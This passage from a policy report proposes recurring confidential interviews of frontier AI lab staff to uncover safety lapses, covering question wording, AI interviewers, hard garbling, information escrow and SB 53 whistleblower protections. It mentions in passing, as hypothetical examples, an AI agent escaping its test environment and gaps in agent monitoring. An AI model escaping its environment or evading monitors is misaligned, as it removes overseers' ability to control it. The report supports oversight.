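Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, mainly because companies often change their internal systems. A fixed schedule also gives a company time to make conditions look better than usual. If continuous access isn't possible, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. Unannounced visits show normal conditions better but are harder to arrange, because the company may need to vet visitors or free up staff at short notice.

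Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026) offers a compromise called a semi-announced audit, which takes place at some point within an agreed window of at least three weeks. Interviewers could schedule each quarter's interviews the same way.

If a lab makes a risky decision and carries it out within six weeks, the whole episode will fall between two quarterly rounds of interviews about half the time. Staff can still describe it later, but by then the model may be public. Spreading the same 60 interviews over the quarter, at about five a week, would shorten the wait. However, if the company then receives an awkward question, it will suspect the few people interviewed that week. A good arrangement might be to hold the main interviews in quarterly batches and keep someone on site in between to handle incidents and take requests to talk.

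Frequency matters less than the quality of each round. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a new problem begins. Sergeant's formulas imply that, after many quarters in which interviews find no problem, confidence that none exists levels off at about 97% if each round has a 78% chance of finding an existing problem, but at 44% if that chance is only 17%.

The interviews would take little of the company's staff time. Interviews took 30 to 45 minutes in *When technology is not enough* and 40 to 60 minutes in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. At 90 minutes per respondent, including scheduling and preparation, 60 interviews a quarter would take 90 staff hours, or 360 hours a year. That averages less than two and a half hours a year per person in the 150-person group, though some of those hours would fall just before a release, when staff can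 least spare them.

The interviewing body would do most of the work. If two people attend each one-hour interview, one asking questions and one taking notes, and they spend another four staff hours on preparation, writing up and checking, each interview takes six staff hours. Four rounds of 60 interviews would take 1,440 hours a year, somewhat less than one full-time job. Interviewing all 150 people every quarter would take two full-time staff. The monthly rounds that Wasil and Smith's group suggested in 2024 would take about two and a half, even with only 60 people in each round.

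## Asking questions that get candid answers

Holding more interviews does little to make up for a lack of candour. In the 150-person example, if each person who knows about the problem has only a 5% chance of speaking up, going from 60 to 120 interviews still leaves a 61% chance of missing it. Better questions can make staff more candid, though survey research suggests the gains are modest.

### Why staff hold back

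*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists reasons employees might withhold or alter what they tell an outside reviewer. They may fear retaliation from managers or peers. They may doubt that speaking will change anything, or want to protect a well-paid job. Some will have signed confidentiality agreements and won't know what they are allowed to say. Teams can also develop a code of silence. The paper cites research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and frontier lab staff who hold equity share a large reward.

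Loyalty and belief in the company's mission probably make staff less candid too. An engineer who thinks her employer is the most careful of the frontier labs may reason that a damaging report would mostly help its rivals. A promise of confidentiality won't change her mind, because she isn't afraid of retaliation.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) offers a way to sort these reasons. Blair, Coppock and Moor argue that people misreport on a sensitive subject only when four conditions hold at once: they have someone in mind, believe that person could work out their answer, think that person would prefer a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. That person may be an employer, the interviewer, or the respondent.

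If a respondent is worried about a manager, a believable promise of confidentiality removes that reason to hold back. It won't help with an engineer who plays down a skipped test because she wants to keep thinking of her company as the responsible one. Factual questions are probably the best approach with her, since slanting an opinion is easier than denying an event.

Staff who don't know what they may say need to hear it from the company. Homewood and colleagues recommend that managers explain employees' legal obligations and what they should share with reviewers. For staff who think speaking is pointless, each round should start with an account of what changed after the last one. The paper also suggests bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance, but these could make interviews less candid, because an employee who would lose a bonus over a skipped test has one more reason not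 to mention it.

### What survey experiments found

Most experiments on sensitive questions are about drugs, sex or politics, and none of the main reviews covers AI companies. In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. People edit their answers, more or less deliberately, to avoid embarrassment in front of the interviewer or trouble with someone else.

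It helps to let people record their own answers. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites an estimate by Tourangeau and Yan, based on seven studies, that respondents typically reported 1.3 times as much illicit drug use this way as they did to an interviewer. The paper's own meta-analysis, which covered 48 samples and about 125,000 people, found that the odds of admitting to a sensitive behaviour were 1.19 times as high on a computer questionnaire as on a paper one. If 10% of people admitted something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer. In the American samples, the difference was larger for more sensitive behaviours and for people who answered alone. But the samples had a median age of 19, and most of the comparisons concerned alcohol, tobacco or drugs.

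These studies generally assume that more admissions mean more honesty, and a few researchers have been able to check this. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* reports an experiment that randomly assigned recent university graduates to different ways of answering and compared their answers with university records. Gnambs and Kaspar cite it among the studies suggesting that accuracy rises along with admissions.

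Suppose self-completion on a tablet raised the chance that a staff member who knows about a problem would disclose it by the same factor of 1.3. If that chance started at 30%, the chance of finding the problem with 60 interviews in the relevant teams would rise from 78% to 87%. If it started at 5%, as it might if staff distrust the programme, the chance of finding the problem would rise only from 22% to 27%.

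*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled experiments on promises of confidentiality. It found that stronger promises did not improve responses in general, but did produce a small, statistically significant improvement when the questions were sensitive.

Elaborate promises about data protection can even make people less willing to take part. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990, *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*) invited randomly chosen residents of a German town to take part in a survey called "Citizen 1988". Half of the invitations included a detailed assurance and a leaflet on data protection. Among the 125 people the researchers could reach, 42% of those who had received no assurance agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received the leaflet.

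An experiment with 48 students suggested why. Students who saw the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions, and thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands. A single sentence promising anonymity did not have these effects.

Only the leaflet in the invitations suggested that the subject was sensitive. Hippler and colleagues expected promises of confidentiality to help when the subject is obviously sensitive, as it would be in an interview about safety lapses. A lab interviewer should probably make a short promise aloud and bring the full terms on paper for anyone who asks, as many engineers will.

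### How much people hide

Newer work suggests that people hide less than researchers often assume. Blair and colleagues pooled 264 list experiments, in which half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to, without revealing who they are.

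The researchers compared these estimates with answers to direct questions. On topics where they expected understatement, it averaged 4 percentage points, and where they expected overstatement, it averaged 12. The bias varied widely by topic. Direct questions about racial and religious prejudice showed little clear bias, but people under authoritarian governments overstated their support for the regime by 14 points. That case may be the closest parallel to a lab, because lab employees also know which answer a powerful organisation would like to hear, though the stakes for them are much lower.

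The average bias of 4 percentage points is a share of everyone surveyed, including those with nothing to hide, so it can be small even when most people who know about a problem don't disclose it. Suppose interviewers spoke to everybody in the company with 1,500 staff and 15 knowers, and 70% of the knowers kept quiet. The result would understate the share of staff who knew by only 0.7 percentage points, even though ten or eleven of the 15 had concealed the problem.

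List experiments need far more people than an interview programme would include. If 60 respondents were split into two equal groups, and their counts had a standard deviation of about one statement, the estimate would have a standard error of about 26 percentage points.

### An order for the interview

An interview that applies these findings can fit in an hour. It should open with a statement of about a minute that promises only what the interviewing body can deliver. The interviewer could say, "We're asking everyone on your team the same questions. We won't tell your company what you said. If you describe an immediate danger to people, we may have to act on it, and we'd talk to you first. You can skip any question."

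In an experiment, Eleanor Singer found that people promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer sensitive questions. She also found hints that asking for a signature before the interview made people more guarded. Lab staff could consent aloud at the start and sign at the end, when they know what they have said.

Easy factual questions come next, such as what the respondent worked on this month and who approves the results. They let the respondent settle in, and the answers show the interviewer which later questions apply. For example, someone who has never run a safety test can't say much about how the team runs them.

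Before asking for any opinion, the interviewer asks about the most recent concrete event: "Take me through the last evaluation you ran, from the request to the write-up." A respondent who has just described stopping a test two days early will find it awkward to call the testing thorough. If the opinion comes first, the respondent may adjust the account to match it. A concrete account also gives the interviewer dates and names to check.

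Questions about colleagues, which nuclear inspectors also use, come next. An interviewer might ask, "What do people on your team do when a test won't finish before the deadline?" The interviewer should then ask what the respondent personally saw, since ten respondents may all be describing the same engineer.

Interviewers should ask for forecasts as numbers. For example, they could ask how many months a safeguard will keep working, and request a best guess, a low figure and a high figure. The respondent should choose the low and high figures by giving the true figure a 10% chance of falling below the range and a 10% chance of falling above it. After several rounds, the interviewing body can check whether about 80% of outcomes fell inside the ranges. Numbers also avoid the vagueness of words such as "unlikely" in Anthropic's 2026 survey.

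Respondents should answer the most sensitive questions on a tablet while the interviewer looks away. Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, report that this can substantially increase people's willingness to answer during a face-to-face survey. They think people are often willing to give an answer as long as it isn't attached to their name. Duke University's *Tipsheet Sensitive Questions* (2020) advises repeating the promise of confidentiality when the sensitive questions begin, so the tablet's first screen should include it.

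Respondents might answer questions on the tablet about whether they have skipped a required step in the past three months, have decided against raising a concern, or have been told by anyone at the company what to say in the interview. The tablet could also record a fixed share of answers as "yes" at random, a technique called hard garbling. Interviewers can't follow up on answers they can't see, so the last question could be whether the respondent would like to discuss any of this now, on another day or not at all.

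The interviewer ends by asking, "What should I have asked you about that I didn't?" They should then wait, because a good answer may take time. Even a respondent with no problem to report may suggest a better question for the next round.

Respondents also want to know why an outsider needs the information. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) describes interviews in which people decided whether to share something private by judging whether the organisation was legitimate and the question relevant to its work. The research recommended explaining the purpose of particular questions rather than giving one general explanation for the whole questionnaire, and warned against topics that seem only distantly related to the purpose. Lab interviewers should be able to justify each question in a sentence, without hinting at the answer they expect.

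### Weak and improved wordings

The improved questions in the table follow the same principles, but nobody has tested them on lab staff.

| Topic | Weak wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped safety tests | Does your team always complete the required safety tests before a release? | Think of the last model your team tested. Which planned tests, if any, did you shorten, postpone or drop? |
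| Monitoring of AI agents | Are you confident that the company monitors its AI agents properly? | Think of the last agent you set to work. Who or what was checking its actions? |
| Strength of safeguards | Would you agree that the new safeguards are unlikely to fail soon? | What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an outsider gets round the biological-weapons safeguards within three months of release? |

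In the first weak question, the words "always" and "required" make the proper answer obvious. A respondent could also say yes in good faith if the company had quietly shortened the list of required tests. The improved version is about planned tests and presents dropping one as something ordinary teams do. Without the phrase "if any", a cautious respondent might offer a trivial change just to have an answer.

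The question about confidence encourages staff to vouch for their colleagues. Many of them won't know how the monitoring works and will answer out of loyalty. Asking about one agent gets respondents to report what they know, and makes "I'm not sure" a useful answer. If 20 of 60 people can't say who was checking their agent, the interviewing body has learned something about oversight, even if the monitors were running the whole time.

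The last weak question pushes the respondent to agree and leaves "fail" and "soon" undefined. The improved version still needs a definition of getting round a safeguard, and the interviewer should read out that definition in the same words every time.

### Fixed questions and follow-up

Asking the same list of questions in every round lets interviewers compare answers over time. If 10 of 60 respondents say in March that their team dropped a planned test, and 25 of 60 say so in June, something has probably changed, unless the June interviewers asked about "skipped" tests instead or pressed harder. However, a fixed list covers only the problems its writers thought of, and a company can learn the questions and prepare its staff for them.

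A sensible compromise is to spend about half the hour on fixed questions and the rest on follow-up. The interviewer can ask for brief clarification during the fixed questions but should save longer follow-ups for afterwards, so that a long discussion of one topic doesn't influence later answers. The tablet questions, which are also fixed, should come late because they are the most sensitive.

Fixed questions and follow-up produce different kinds of evidence. Suppose three people mention, during follow-up, that a team shares passwords to a restricted system. The interviewing body can't report that three of 60 staff knew about it, because it never asked the other 57. But it can investigate straight away and add a fixed question about password sharing to the next round.

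Some fixed questions will turn out to be bad. Rewording one makes its answers hard to compare with those from earlier rounds, so for one round the interviewers could ask half of the respondents the old version and half the new one. With 30 people in each half, this would reveal only large differences, but it is better than guessing how the new wording affects the answers.

### Who should ask the questions

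Follow-up questions depend on what the interviewer knows. If an engineer says the team ran the standard evaluations, an expert knows to ask which version of the model they tested, since the company may have kept training it afterwards. A generalist would write down the answer without asking about the version.

Few organisations both understand frontier AI and have experience interviewing staff for compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues judge that AI evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI well but have no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are practised at interviewing staff but know little about frontier AI. The paper suggests that firms could work together. If the interviewing body sends two people, a trained interviewer could ask the fixed questions and a technical expert could lead the follow-up.

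However, an interviewer's expertise can also make respondents less candid. Blair and colleagues think the interviewer is perhaps the person whose opinion respondents care about most. An engineer may not want to look careless in front of a researcher she admires or might work with next year. This is a realistic possibility for METR, whose staff have friends at AI companies. Interviewers should at least not interview people they know socially.

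Rapport can build trust over several rounds, but it can also make people less frank, because they may not want to disappoint an interviewer who will be back in three months. In the 1984 round of a long-running American survey of young people, underreporting of drug use depended partly on how familiar respondents were with the interviewer, and it seemed more likely when the situation encouraged socially acceptable answers.

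The interviewing body could keep the same interviewer for most respondents and assign a new one each round to a few chosen at random. If the new interviewers hear about more problems, respondents may be holding back from interviewers they know. Having respondents enter their most awkward answers on a tablet also helps, because they don't have to say them to someone they know.

### AI interviewers

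An AI interviewer could question all 150 people in the relevant teams every quarter, a job that would otherwise take two full-time staff. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or an AI system. Interviews in both groups lasted about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from students. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software and the same trial, reports no significant difference in how specific or relevant the answers were, but cautions that this doesn't mean AI can replace expert interviewers.

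Getting more text from an interviewee doesn't guarantee more depth. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a voice-based AI that interviewed 15 students. Of the turns in which the AI asked something, only 9% probed for an example or more detail. In 29% it asked several questions at once, despite instructions to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. The system used an OpenAI voice model from June 2025, and a current model might well do better.

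Zhang and colleagues found social problems that a better model may not solve. Students felt less pressure with the AI but also elaborated less, and their trust depended partly on what using an AI suggested about the organisers. Lab staff who expect an inspector and get a chatbot may conclude that nobody important is listening.

People do seem fairly comfortable with AI interviewers:

- Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics, such as personal finances and crime, with an AI as with a person.
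- Participants in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated the AI polite, clear and impartial, though they gave it lower marks for compassion.
- Of 66 respondents in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. Yet on a scale between the two kinds of interviewer, 38% leaned towards the human and 20% towards the AI.

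How comfortable interviewees feel is a poor measure of how candid they are. A better test would plant a lapse in a workplace exercise and count how many of the people who knew about it reported it to each kind of interviewer.

Lab staff may disclose more to an AI interviewer than to a human one. *Disclose with Care* (2026) notes that people often reveal more sensitive information to computers, and that chatbots with human-like behaviour can draw out still more. It treats this as a threat to privacy. An engineer could lose their job over an answer, so an interviewing body shouldn't use a system that gets people to say more than they meant to.

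At a frontier lab, staff would also want to know whose model was interviewing them. Anthropic's engineers may not want to confide in Claude, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to let them describe its secrets to a model hosted by OpenAI. The interviewing body could run an open-weight model on its own computers, much as Guven and colleagues used a locally hosted system. For now, AI seems best suited to the fixed questions, which should be worded the same way each time and need little probing. Using it for those would leave the human interviewers more time for follow-up.

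## Keeping an answer from being traced to a person

Taking the name off an interview note often fails to hide who spoke, because people can work it out from what was said. This is called deductive disclosure. Suppose an evaluation team has six members, and the interviewing body reports that one of them saw a colleague stop a biological-weapons test two days early to free up computing time. The team's manager remembers that only two people were working on that test, and knows that only one of them had an interview that month.

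The details that identify a speaker are often the ones that make the remark useful. Sometimes the interviewing body can find the same fact elsewhere. For example, if test logs also show that a test was stopped early, it can cite the logs and leave the interview out. It can also ask respondents, before the interview ends, which details only a few people know, since an outsider can't guess that only one engineer in the company still calls a tool by its old name.

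Counts can also reveal what individuals said. Suppose the interviewing body reports that three of the six people on the evaluation team skipped a required step, and that four of the seven people in the wider department did. Anyone can subtract to learn that the seventh person reported skipping it. The usual remedy is a minimum group size, such as reporting no figures for groups of fewer than ten. The minimum also has to cover the differences between groups and between rounds, because a count that drops by one when one person leaves is just as revealing. But with a minimum of ten, a team of six never gets its own figure, so a problem confined to that team may be hidden in a larger group's average.

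### Clues left by the interview itself

Managers may also learn a good deal from how an interview took place, even if they never see the notes.

| Clue | How it could expose a respondent | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | A shared calendar shows an hour with an outside visitor | Reserve an hour for everyone in the group, under the same neutral title |
| Rooms | Colleagues see who goes in, or hear through the wall | Hold interviews off site, or by phone outside working hours |
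| Company laptops | The employer may log calls, files and keystrokes | Use only the interviewing body's devices |
| Chat logs | The company can search messages about the interview | Make arrangements on personal phones, and ask respondents not to discuss interviews at work |
| Writing style | Colleagues recognise a turn of phrase in a typed answer | Paraphrase typed answers, and never quote them |
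| Timing of follow-up questions | A request for a log the morning after an interview points to the person interviewed | Hold requests until the round ends, and ask several teams for the same records |

METR warned staff about some of these slips in a confidentiality policy it described in February 2026. The policy protects AI developers' secrets rather than respondents, but much of it would apply to these interviews too. METR warns staff about event titles shown on displays outside meeting rooms and about rooms with poor soundproofing. It also tells them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to something, since a denial narrows the possibilities. An interviewer has the same problem when a manager asks, "It wasn't Priya, was it?" If the interviewer says no whenever the guess is wrong, a refusal to answer amounts to a yes, so the only safe habit is to refuse every time. METR uses mock questioning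 to help new staff practice for such moments, and it keeps a log of slips and near misses.

Delayed reporting hides which week a remark came from. If the interviewing body holds its findings until the end of the quarter, a manager trying to identify a source has 60 possible people to consider instead of the five interviewed in a given week. The delay is harmless for a finding about workload but could be serious for one about a model that is about to be released, so interviewers can't delay reporting the immediate dangers they reserve the right to act on.

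### Storing names and notes

Deleting a record is the simplest way to protect it. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for a phone survey about harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories. The researchers would delete names and phone numbers once the survey ended. Neither the factories nor the clothing company that buys from them would see the data during the survey. Before publishing any of the data, the researchers would merge categories that might identify someone.

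A recurring programme needs to know whom it has already interviewed and how their answers have changed, so it can't delete everything. It can keep two files, one matching names to random codes and the other holding the interview notes, labelled only with those codes. Different people should hold the two files, so that a thief or a careless employee exposes only one. This doesn't help if a court orders the interviewing body to produce both. Destroying the file that matches names to codes after a year or so would limit the damage, but it would make old findings harder to check.

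Some researchers have tried to build surveys that never hold information linking answers to a person. Blanchard and Gabasova (2018), in *Vision*, describe a design for workplace surveys in which the server doesn't store even coded identities. InfoQ's *An Overview of ANONIZE* presents a cryptographic system meant to stop outsiders or repeat voters from flooding a survey, without asking anyone to log in by name. Both systems suit questionnaires, but they can't make a face-to-face conversation anonymous.

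### Randomized response

Another approach is to make the stored answer prove very little, even with a name attached. Stanley Warner proposed the first method of this kind, randomized response, in 1965. In one common version, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. The respondent says "yes" on a 1 or 2, regardless of the truth, and otherwise answers honestly. About a third of people will say "yes" because of the die, so if 40% say it in total, the true rate is about (40 − 33.3)/66.7, or 10%. Nobody can tell which of the individual "yes" answers were honest.

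The method depends on people following the die roll. An engineer who has nothing to report and rolls a 1 may still say "no" because she doesn't want a "yes" next to her name. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that respondents often do this. Each one who does makes the remaining "yes" answers more incriminating, and if nobody follows the roll, every "yes" is an admission. The problem probably gets worse when a workplace repeats the survey, because staff learn how it works and a manager can tell them to say "no" whatever they roll.

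### Hard garbling

Hard garbling gives the die to the software. The system records every "yes" as "yes", but it also turns each "no" into a "yes" with a fixed probability g. The observed rate of "yes" is then the true rate plus g times everyone else, which rearranges to:

true rate = (observed rate − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose g is 0.2 and the system records "yes" for 52 of 200 respondents, or 26%. The estimated true rate is (0.26 − 0.2)/0.8, which is 7.5%, or about 15 people. The other 37 recorded "yes" answers came from the software. So a manager who stole the file and found an employee marked "yes" would have only a 29% chance of being right that the employee had said it. (The "true rate" here is the share of people who chose to answer "yes". Anyone who knew of a problem and still said "no" is missing from it.)

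Garbling gives less cover when the problem is common. If half the staff would say "yes", 83% of the recorded "yes" answers are genuine, so garbling hides little, though each person who says "yes" then has many colleagues who would say the same.

Repeated interviews can also undo the protection. If the software makes a fresh random choice each quarter, someone who always says "no" has a 0.16% chance of being recorded as "yes" four times in a row. If 7.5% of employees truly answer "yes", an employee with four recorded "yes" answers is about 98% likely to be one of them. So garbled answers shouldn't be stored under a name or code that carries over between rounds, even though this prevents tracking individuals on those questions.

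### The cost in precision

In the example, the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74/200)/0.8, or about 3.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 15%. Direct questions would have given a standard error of 1.9 points if people answered them just as honestly, so garbling reduces precision as much as discarding more than three quarters of the interviews would.

With 60 respondents, the standard error rises to 7.1 points, nearly as large as the estimate. About 11% of the time, the software would by chance record so few "yes" answers that the formula would give a negative rate.

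Boudreau and colleagues reduce this noise with what they call blocking. The software decides beforehand that exactly 20 in every 100 respondents will get a "yes", whatever they say, instead of deciding separately at random for each person, so the number of automatic answers no longer varies by chance. By their formula, blocking would cut the standard error from 3.9 points to about 2.1 with 200 respondents, and from 7.1 to about 3.8 with 60, which is close to what direct questions would give.

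However, blocking gives people less protection if the file leaks. If everyone knows that the software assigns exactly one "yes" in a team of five, and the file shows two, at least one person in the team really answered "yes". In a lab, blocking across the whole round of interviews would be safer than blocking within each team.

### Why a noisier answer might be a more honest one

The theory behind hard garbling starts with a manager who threatens to punish complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2018), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a game between an overseer, a manager who may misbehave, and an employee who could report it. If the overseer steps in only after a complaint, the manager can infer that the employee complained and can threaten to punish the employee whenever the overseer steps in. If the overseer responds too readily to complaints, the employee will stop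 making them. Making some interventions random helps. At a frontier lab, for example, the interviewing body could each quarter inspect the testing records of a few teams that nobody had complained about.

Boudreau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a survey. In their model, a harassed worker says "yes" if

B + (1 − g)(S − pC) ≥ 0

where B is the satisfaction of having spoken, S is the good that a recorded report does, p is the chance of a leak as the worker sees it, and C is the cost of being suspected. Raising g lowers C, since a recorded "yes" is weaker evidence against the person. It also shrinks the whole second term, because a worker who says "no" may end up with a recorded "yes" anyway. So the method works partly by making silence less safe, and some employees could fairly object to that.

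In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) tested the theory on 720 students in Lausanne, in 36 laboratory sessions held in 2015. The theory predicted that hard garbling would do better than direct questions, but that randomized response would not, because players would learn to ignore the die. Hard garbling did beat direct questions, but randomized response also worked better than predicted. Some players made false accusations, which slightly biased the results. Behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions once players could learn from others' experience. In the 2019 version of the paper, Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations can't rely on randomized response for regular use.

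*Eliciting private information with noise* (2019), a separate laboratory experiment, also found that randomized response made people more truthful, though not completely so. The die might therefore work well enough in a one-off survey of lab staff. The argument for hard garbling is stronger in a quarterly programme, because people have time to learn.

### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

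The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Boudreau and colleagues, who surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer. They asked the workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. For the others, the system automatically recorded two in every ten answers as "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand.

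| Harassment by supervisor | Rate in the control group | Increase from hard garbling (standard error) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (1.5) | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (1.2) | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (1.1) | 271% |

The percentage-point increases are a better guide than the relative ones. The control group had about 400 people, so a rate of 1.5% means about six workers, and one or two more would have changed the 290% increase greatly.

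The researchers also tried two gentler methods. In one, interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, which had no statistically clear effect. In the other, they didn't ask for the worker's team or supervisor. That may have raised reports of physical harassment by about three points, but made no detectable difference to reports of the other two kinds. Not asking for identifying details seems to increase candour less than giving people a way to deny what they said, at least in these factories.

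Confusion alone doesn't seem to explain the increases. About 9% of workers got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but when the researchers counted all of them as having said "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The researchers also asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups answered alike, which suggests that the garbling mattered more than general reassurance that the system was safe. The method didn't seem to upset people. Two weeks later, workers in the garbled group were just as likely to answer a follow-up call, and their mental health and job satisfaction were no worse.

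Nobody could check the reports against what the supervisors had done, so the result shows that workers reported more, not necessarily that they reported more truthfully. A larger trial was meant to partly address this by asking 5,377 workers, among other things, whether anyone had died in an accident at their factory, which the researchers could compare with newspaper reports. Its design also gave both groups more similar assurances and compared garbling rates of 1% and 20%. If 5.7% of workers would say "yes", a recorded "yes" is genuine 86% of the time at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one, so workers who understand this should speak up more at 20%. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) gives a planned end date of March 2026 but no results.

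Engineers at AI labs would find the mechanism easier to follow than the factory workers, who averaged under seven years of schooling. But the factory workers were reporting what someone had done to them, whereas a lab respondent will often have watched a lapse or taken part in it. Boudreau and colleagues point out that witnesses run the same risk of retaliation as victims and may gain less from speaking.

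Engineers would also want proof that the software does what the interviewer claims. One interviewer in Bangladesh didn't follow the procedure for entering garbled answers, so the researchers had to discard 101 of that interviewer's surveys. An interviewing body could publish its code and let staff enter "no" a hundred times on a practice tablet, where about 20 of the answers should change to "yes".

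### When to count and when to follow a lead

Garbling suits questions about how common something is, such as the tablet questions on skipped steps and unraised concerns. A rise from 8% to 25% would be worth knowing about even if nobody could identify the 25%.

This method doesn't suit a specific lead. If an engineer knows that someone switched off the monitoring on a particular cluster, the interviewing body needs to hear which cluster and when, and a recorded "yes" doesn't include those details. Following up all 52 recorded "yes" answers in the example would mean questioning 37 people who had said "no", and it would remove the protection the method gave the other 15.

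The tablet also can't reliably detect a secret that few staff know. In the company where 15 of the 1,500 staff know the secret, a random sample of 200 would include two of them on average. If each has a 30% chance of disclosing it, they would add an average of less than one genuine "yes" to about 40 automatic ones. Interviewers are better off asking about such a secret in ordinary confidential conversations, and using the tablet to learn whether staff feel able to have those conversations.

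### Information escrow

Some people would report a problem if they knew they weren't the only one. An information escrow, which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out in 2012, keeps a report sealed until others match it. At a lab, an engineer might deposit a dated account of the shortened safety test and ask for its release only if at least one colleague describes the same event. The interviewing body would then receive both accounts at once, so neither person would have to go first. Without a match, it would never see the engineer's account.

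The drawback is that the escrow keeps a report sealed until a second person makes a matching one. If 12 of the 150 people in the relevant teams know about the shortened test, then with 60 interviews and a 30% disclosure probability, there is a 78% chance that at least one person reports it but only a 43% chance that two or more do. The escrow would have to raise the disclosure probability to about 56% for the chance of a match to reach 78%. If only three people know, the chance of a match at a 30% disclosure probability is about 4%.

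The Bangladeshi survey suggests that escrow would have done little there. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that, among teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second, compared with 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They had garbled answers from only about seven workers per team, so some workers who appeared to be the only victim on their team may not have been. Still, a rule that required two complaints would have missed most cases. Escrow is more promising for reports of a shortened safety test, because several people usually know about the same decision.

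An escrow also needs to choose carefully which reports to match. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a court that adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence. In their model, severe punishment can make witness reports almost worthless and offences frequent. An interview programme rarely punishes anyone, but an escrow would still do better to match accounts of the same event than to count complaints about the same manager.

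Someone also has to read the sealed reports to see whether they match, since two engineers may describe the same meeting quite differently. That reader shouldn't be a company employee or one of the regular interviewers. Depositors shouldn't learn when a match occurs, or a manager could file a false report to find out whether anyone else had filed a real one. Depositors should be able to change the terms later, for example by asking for their report to be released on the day they leave the company.

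## What the law protects and where it leaves staff exposed

If an engineer's answer gets back to her employer despite these precautions, she has to rely on the law. Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The company could also withhold new equity or give her a bad reference. It could sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets, and in serious cases prosecutors could charge her with stealing trade secrets. The law's protection against these consequences depends mainly on whom she was talking to and whether she was describing something illegal.

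### Illegal acts and other worries

Suppose an employee said in an interview that her team had stopped a biological-weapons test two days early. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the framework promised the full test, stopping early may be illegal. Any employee would then be legally protected in reporting it to a government agency, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, because section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already covers reports of illegal acts. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, but not proof. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that this protection applies even if the recipient already knows about the violation, which would help when several colleagues describe the same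 lapse.

If the framework doesn't say how long the test should run, stopping early probably breaks no law, and far fewer people are protected. SB 53 then protects only "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

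The Institute for Law & AI argues that this threshold will discourage people from speaking, because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to calculate. Read literally, it excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a cyberattack of any size if a person directs it. The term "covered employee" is also unclear. It could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts of the bill included them, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

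Many of the answers an interview programme needs fall outside both kinds of protection. An engineer might describe an AI agent that got out of its test environment for an hour and did no harm, a doubt that a manager dismissed, or a guess that a safeguard will fail by spring. In these cases, the company may have broken no law, and the engineer may have no reason to expect 50 deaths.

### Answers to a government examiner

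Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. An examiner from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would presumably count as a federal authority, though the law doesn't define the term. Section 1102.5 also covers employees who give information to a public body conducting an inquiry, but only if they have reason to think the information reveals a violation.

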